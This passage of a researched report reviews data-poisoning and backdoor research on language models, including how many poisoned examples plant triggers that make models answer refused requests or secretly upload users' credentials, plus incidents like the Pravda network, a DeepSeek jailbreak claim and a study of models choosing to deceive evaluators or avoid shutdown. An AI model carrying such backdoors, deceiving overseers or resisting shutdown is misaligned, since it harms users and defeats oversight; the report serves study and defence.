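In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training completely disabled a backdoor. That backdoor made the model answer requests it should refuse, which was also the aim of the backdoor that failed for Zhang and colleagues. Safety training directly counters such behaviour, whereas the clean training in Hu and colleagues' experiment did not target the command they had planted. So post-training may remove mainly the behaviours it covers. The results of *Sleeper Agents* fit this explanation less well, because some of its safety training involved searching for the bad behaviour and training against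 it, and this may only have taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) added a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor would disappear too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent, adding the second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original ones, and training the second one away removed nearly all the rest. But the original backdoors were added through fine-tuning, and one learned in pretraining might be harder to remove. Souly and colleagues found that their German-switching backdoor faded slowly when pretraining continued on clean text. It is still unknown how midtraining, a stage many developers now use, affects poison.

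### Poisoned instructions, feedback and code

Someone with access to post-training data, such as a contractor, can poison much smaller datasets. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the sentiment of text containing a chosen phrase. According to Bowen and colleagues' summary, the error rate was 40 per cent for a model of 770 million parameters and close to 100 per cent for models of 3 and 11 billion. But when Wan and colleagues tried to degrade the models' answers in general, the largest model was the most resistant.

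Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that attackers can also poison the human preference data used to train assistants, so that a trigger unlocks harmful answers to any request. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports a similar attack on example answers. Poisoning 2 per cent of the examples that teach refusal made the backdoor work on over 90 per cent of triggered prompts, until later training on clean preference data disabled it.

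*You Autocomplete Me* (2021) and *TrojanPuzzle* (2024) examined poisoned models that suggest insecure code to programmers. Bowen and colleagues found a code backdoor harder to plant than the other behaviours they tested. With 100 poisoned examples among 5,000, GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well, but most of the OpenAI models they tried did not. Hu and colleagues are particularly worried that attackers could aim to make a model insert subtle vulnerabilities tailored to each program. They say it is unknown whether poisoned pretraining data could instil this behaviour as durably as the behaviour of producing a fixed command.

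Newer fine-tuning experiments confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies with the behaviour being taught. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) needed only about 50 examples in which a model answers a harmful request containing a trigger with only the word "Sure". Some models then went on to give the harmful answer, although the training data contained no harmful answers. The threshold was about the same for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

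In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to train an agent to do its job while secretly uploading the user's credentials in response to a trigger. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and it commonly took hold only with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, results depended partly on chance, and four runs on the same mixture of data ended with success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent. The attacker also needed at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. With fewer, the agent often uploaded credentials without the trigger, exposing the backdoor.

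Adding clean data can make poisoned data work when it would fail alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt requesting one contained a certain name. Trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. After the team mixed in 100,000 clean lists requested without the name, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the name appeared. The clean lists probably taught it that the name, not the task, distinguished the poisoned examples. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. A developer could therefore test a supplier's dataset by training on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding its own clean data.

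## What has been seen in deployed models, and how security bodies rate the risk

People who study a deployed model can usually see only its answers, unlike those who run training experiments. A suspicious answer could come from poisoned training data, a page the chatbot has just retrieved, or something else. In most of the publicised cases, the main question is which of these caused the answer.

### The Pravda network

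Pravda is a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Several research groups suspect that its operators write mainly for machines, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories, according to Heise's *Poisoning training data*. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33 per cent of the time. The chatbots identified the stories as disinformation another 48 per cent of the time and gave inconclusive answers in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. NewsGuard's own summary describes an effort to infiltrate the chatbots' "retrieved data", although Heise's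 headline suggests an attack on training.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a very different result. In April 2025 its researchers gave each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8 per cent), and only four of those used the site to back up a falsehood.

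Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. All 34 Pravda citations came from ten of the 13 prompts, five of them NewsGuard's and five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. The other three prompts, which dealt with well-known claims the press had already debunked, produced none. The researchers blame data voids, topics that reliable outlets don't cover. If someone asks about a battle that never took place, and no newspaper has written about it, a web search finds only the sites that made it up. The chatbot then summarises those sites, even if its training data is perfectly clean.

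The researchers also complain that NewsGuard withheld its full set of prompts and confused responses that repeated a claim with those that debunked it. The first complaint is fair, but the second is hard to reconcile with the breakdown in The Decoder, which lists debunking separately.

Their own study doesn't rule out grooming. They expected successful grooming to show up across all kinds of prompts, but in training, too, planted text should have the most influence on subjects where nothing contradicts it. Data voids don't rule out manipulation either, since a propagandist who invents a story is deliberately exploiting one. The study does undermine the use of NewsGuard's 33 per cent figure as evidence that Pravda had changed the models themselves.

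A newer audit, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), points more clearly to retrieval. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28 per cent. When asked about the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village in July 2026, Claude attributed the claim to Russian state media and noted that its search had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered the same question eight times, sometimes stating the capture as fact and sometimes reporting no evidence for it.

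The rise from 5 to 70 per cent doesn't mean that chatbots have got worse, because GDI asked only about data voids and counted answers that repeated a claim even if they went on to flag it. GDI also tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's searches, which removed them almost entirely from the results. But in a test of only 34 pairs of answers, Claude's answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before.

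### Propaganda in the training data

Pravda's articles have reached at least the start of the training pipeline. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found 37 of the English-language site's articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly two billion pages in a single monthly crawl, but it could still be a large share of what the web holds on some minor topics.

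To test whether a large model had learned such material, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, the opening of a known article and checked whether the model could continue it. The test couldn't work for Pravda, because most of its articles appeared after the model's data ended in December 2023. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. For many sites run by Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, the crawler had saved only empty pages, because their text, like most web advertisements, loads only in a browser.

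DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which goes further than the evidence. A model that can recite an article may not endorse its claims when a user asks about the subject, and DFRLab didn't test whether it would. The 250-document study, which DFRLab also cites, didn't try to make a model endorse particular claims. Developers can easily exclude a propaganda network's sites once someone has published their addresses. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes blocking domains under EU sanctions, including Pravda's, from the training data of a European language model. Blocking domains would still miss copies of the articles on other sites.

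Copying of this kind has carried state propaganda into training data. The best study of this, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compared Chinese state-coordinated news with CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl. It found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX shared long passages with the state-coordinated news, rising to almost 24 per cent for documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of state outlets would have left most of this text in place.

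The team then continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter open model Llama 2 on articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. Commercial models could complete distinctive state-media phrases 3 to 10 per cent of the time, so their training data probably included those phrases. Waight and colleagues had people blindly compare a commercial model's answers to the same questions in both languages, and the raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75 per cent of cases.

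Each of these findings has other possible explanations. For instance, people who write in Chinese may be more positive about China. Together, though, the findings are good evidence that organised text has shifted deployed models through training, which nobody has shown for Pravda. Waight and colleagues call the mechanism similar to data poisoning but believe the effect has so far been unintentional. The Chinese government wrote an enormous volume of text for Chinese readers over many years, and AI developers collected it.

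### The DeepSeek claim

The incident most often cited as a real poisoning of a major model involves R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher, publishes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) in a public code repository. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that a short prompt mentioning Pliny's work jailbroke R1. The paper concludes that DeepSeek must have trained on the repository and presents the case as proof that poisoning is a tangible threat.

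They infer this from the model's behaviour alone. They give no success rate, no evidence about R1's training data and no comparison with a version of the prompt that names someone else. The prompt also tells the model to free itself from its restrictions, so it may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. Even if Pliny's name made the difference, R1 could have learned about Pliny from other people's posts.

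Web search is another possible explanation. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator say the prompt didn't need a live connection, but they don't describe how they checked. The Stack, a technology news site, reported a very similar case in which Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics. Pliny attributed this to the model's search tool, which had found text that Pliny put online months earlier. Some observers called this poisoned training data too, but Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it retrieves.

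DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone can run the model offline and try the prompt with Pliny's name and with an invented one. A clear difference would rule out search as the explanation and show that the name matters, but only DeepSeek's training records could prove that the repository was the cause.

The policy writers Banerjee and Aarne nonetheless cite the case as evidence that such attacks are already happening. They state that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", but their only source is the post that Pliny co-wrote.

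### Artists' tools and activist campaigns

Artists have the best-known tools for spoiling training data. Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Glaze in 2023 to stop image generators from imitating an artist's style. It makes changes to a picture's pixels that people barely notice, but a model processes the altered picture as work in another style. A model trained on such pictures learns the wrong style. In the team's tests, which included surveys of more than a thousand artists, Glaze disrupted imitation over 92 per cent of the time.

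Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is meant to damage the model. It can alter a picture of a dog so that a model processes it as something closer to a cat, while the caption still reads "dog". After training on enough such examples, the model draws cats when a user asks for dogs. The team found that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the output for a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator. So few are enough because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one subject. However, the team tested this by further training an existing model on about 100,000 clean images, far fewer than a developer would use to build a new one.

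Other researchers soon found ways to clean the pictures. Robert Hönig and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple methods such as upscaling, which redraws an image at a higher resolution, defeated Glaze and similar tools. LightShed, which Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, learns what the alterations look like by comparing pictures before and after treatment, then subtracts them. It detected Nightshade images with 99.98 per cent accuracy and removed enough of the alteration to make them usable for training again. Developers can build a similar tool because anyone can download Nightshade and make examples. Artists are at a disadvantage because they can't update a picture that a crawler has already saved.

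Nobody has publicly shown that Glaze or Nightshade harmed a commercial model. This is only weak evidence that the tools have failed, because companies have little reason to announce such harm and could discard a damaged version before release.

The Poison Fountain campaign, whose faulty code passed an open filter in Zhang and colleagues' tests, is more openly hostile. The Register reported in January 2026 that its anonymous organisers claimed to include employees of American AI companies, and that the 250-document study had inspired them. They read too much into that study. Subtly wrong code has no common trigger and competes with a vast amount of correct code on the same subjects, so 250 documents of it would probably do nothing. No developer has reported any damage from the campaign.

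### Stories about misbehaving AI

Some researchers worry that models learn to misbehave from the many stories, news articles and research papers about misbehaving AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI removed. Others got ordinary text plus machine-written documents in which an AI behaved badly or well in a high-stakes situation. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the data when the team added them during pretraining or midtraining. Some models instead got them in a short extra final stage, where they made up about half of that stage's data.

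The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions. One was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers would want, such as deceiving evaluators or avoiding a shutdown. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight ways of presenting each question. The post-trained models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
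|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour added only in midtraining | 67% | 42% |
| Bad behaviour added only in a short final stage | 74% | 43% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 9% |

Adding bad examples throughout training had a fairly small effect, and after post-training the model trained this way did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make a bad tendency easier for post-training to correct. The same kind of text did more harm when it came late in training, and much of that harm persisted. Good examples had the largest lasting effect.

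There are several reasons not to apply these numbers to frontier models. Choosing between two written options is a crude measure of how an agent acts. The team also wrote the added documents around the same scenarios as the questions. On separate questions, adding documents about bad behaviour throughout training made no difference before post-training (40 per cent either way). Post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by people. The finished Olmo 3 model of similar size chose the misaligned action only 13 per cent of the time on the same test, so the high baseline may partly reflect weak post-training.

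People who write about the dangers of AI aren't poisoning training data, because they aren't trying to make models dangerous. An attacker would mainly learn from the experiment that timing may matter. But someone posting on the web couldn't get anywhere near five billion tokens of planted text into the training data, and outsiders can't choose the stage at which a developer uses their text. Tice and colleagues think that anyone who wanted a misaligned model would have simpler ways to make one.

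### How practitioners and security bodies rate the risk

Companies feared poisoning before modern chatbots existed. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and more of them named poisoning than any other attack as the one that would hurt them most. Yet 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The researchers thought the fear might come from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was soon repeating their racist abuse. People did corrupt a deployed system in that case through what it learned, but Tay learned directly from users, without the curation that web data now goes through before a model is trained on it.

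Two later surveys suggest different levels of risk, though neither was about frontier laboratories. For a 2024 study, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues questioned 271 people who work with AI and found that academic research often assumes attackers have more access than they would in practice. The compliance company IO reported in 2025 that 26 per cent of the British and American organisations it surveyed had suffered a data-poisoning attack in the past year. That figure is very hard to reconcile with the small number of documented cases. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as an attack, and many probably included tampered documents or ordinary bad data.

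OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, placed "data and model poisoning" fourth in the 2025 edition of its top ten risks for applications built on language models. Training-data poisoning was third on the 2023 list, and prompt injection came first on both. Volunteer experts draw up the list, so a high position reflects their judgement rather than a count of incidents. The category covers tampered models and the data that a chatbot searches, as well as training text.

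MITRE ATLAS, an American research organisation's public catalogue of attacks on AI, describes poisoning techniques and includes case studies, including Tay. It doesn't rank the attacks. NIST's 2025 taxonomy defines the attacks, reviews the defences and warns of their limits, but doesn't estimate how likely any particular developer is to be attacked.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on securing AI data. They treat maliciously modified data as one of three main risks, along with the data supply chain and gradual changes in data over time. They recommend hashes, digital signatures and records of where data came from. The guidance describes no previously unpublished incidents, and its warning about web-scale datasets draws on Carlini and colleagues' work on attacks through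 expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots.

None of this guidance is binding on frontier developers. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its only explicit requirement on data poisoning applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Providers of these systems must take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The requirement applies to a frontier laboratory only if it provides such a system itself.

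The Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. These developers must test their models by simulating attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A regulator could reasonably read these duties as covering a planted backdoor, but the Act doesn't specify how a developer should check its training data for one. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists filtering and cleaning training data among the possible safety measures.
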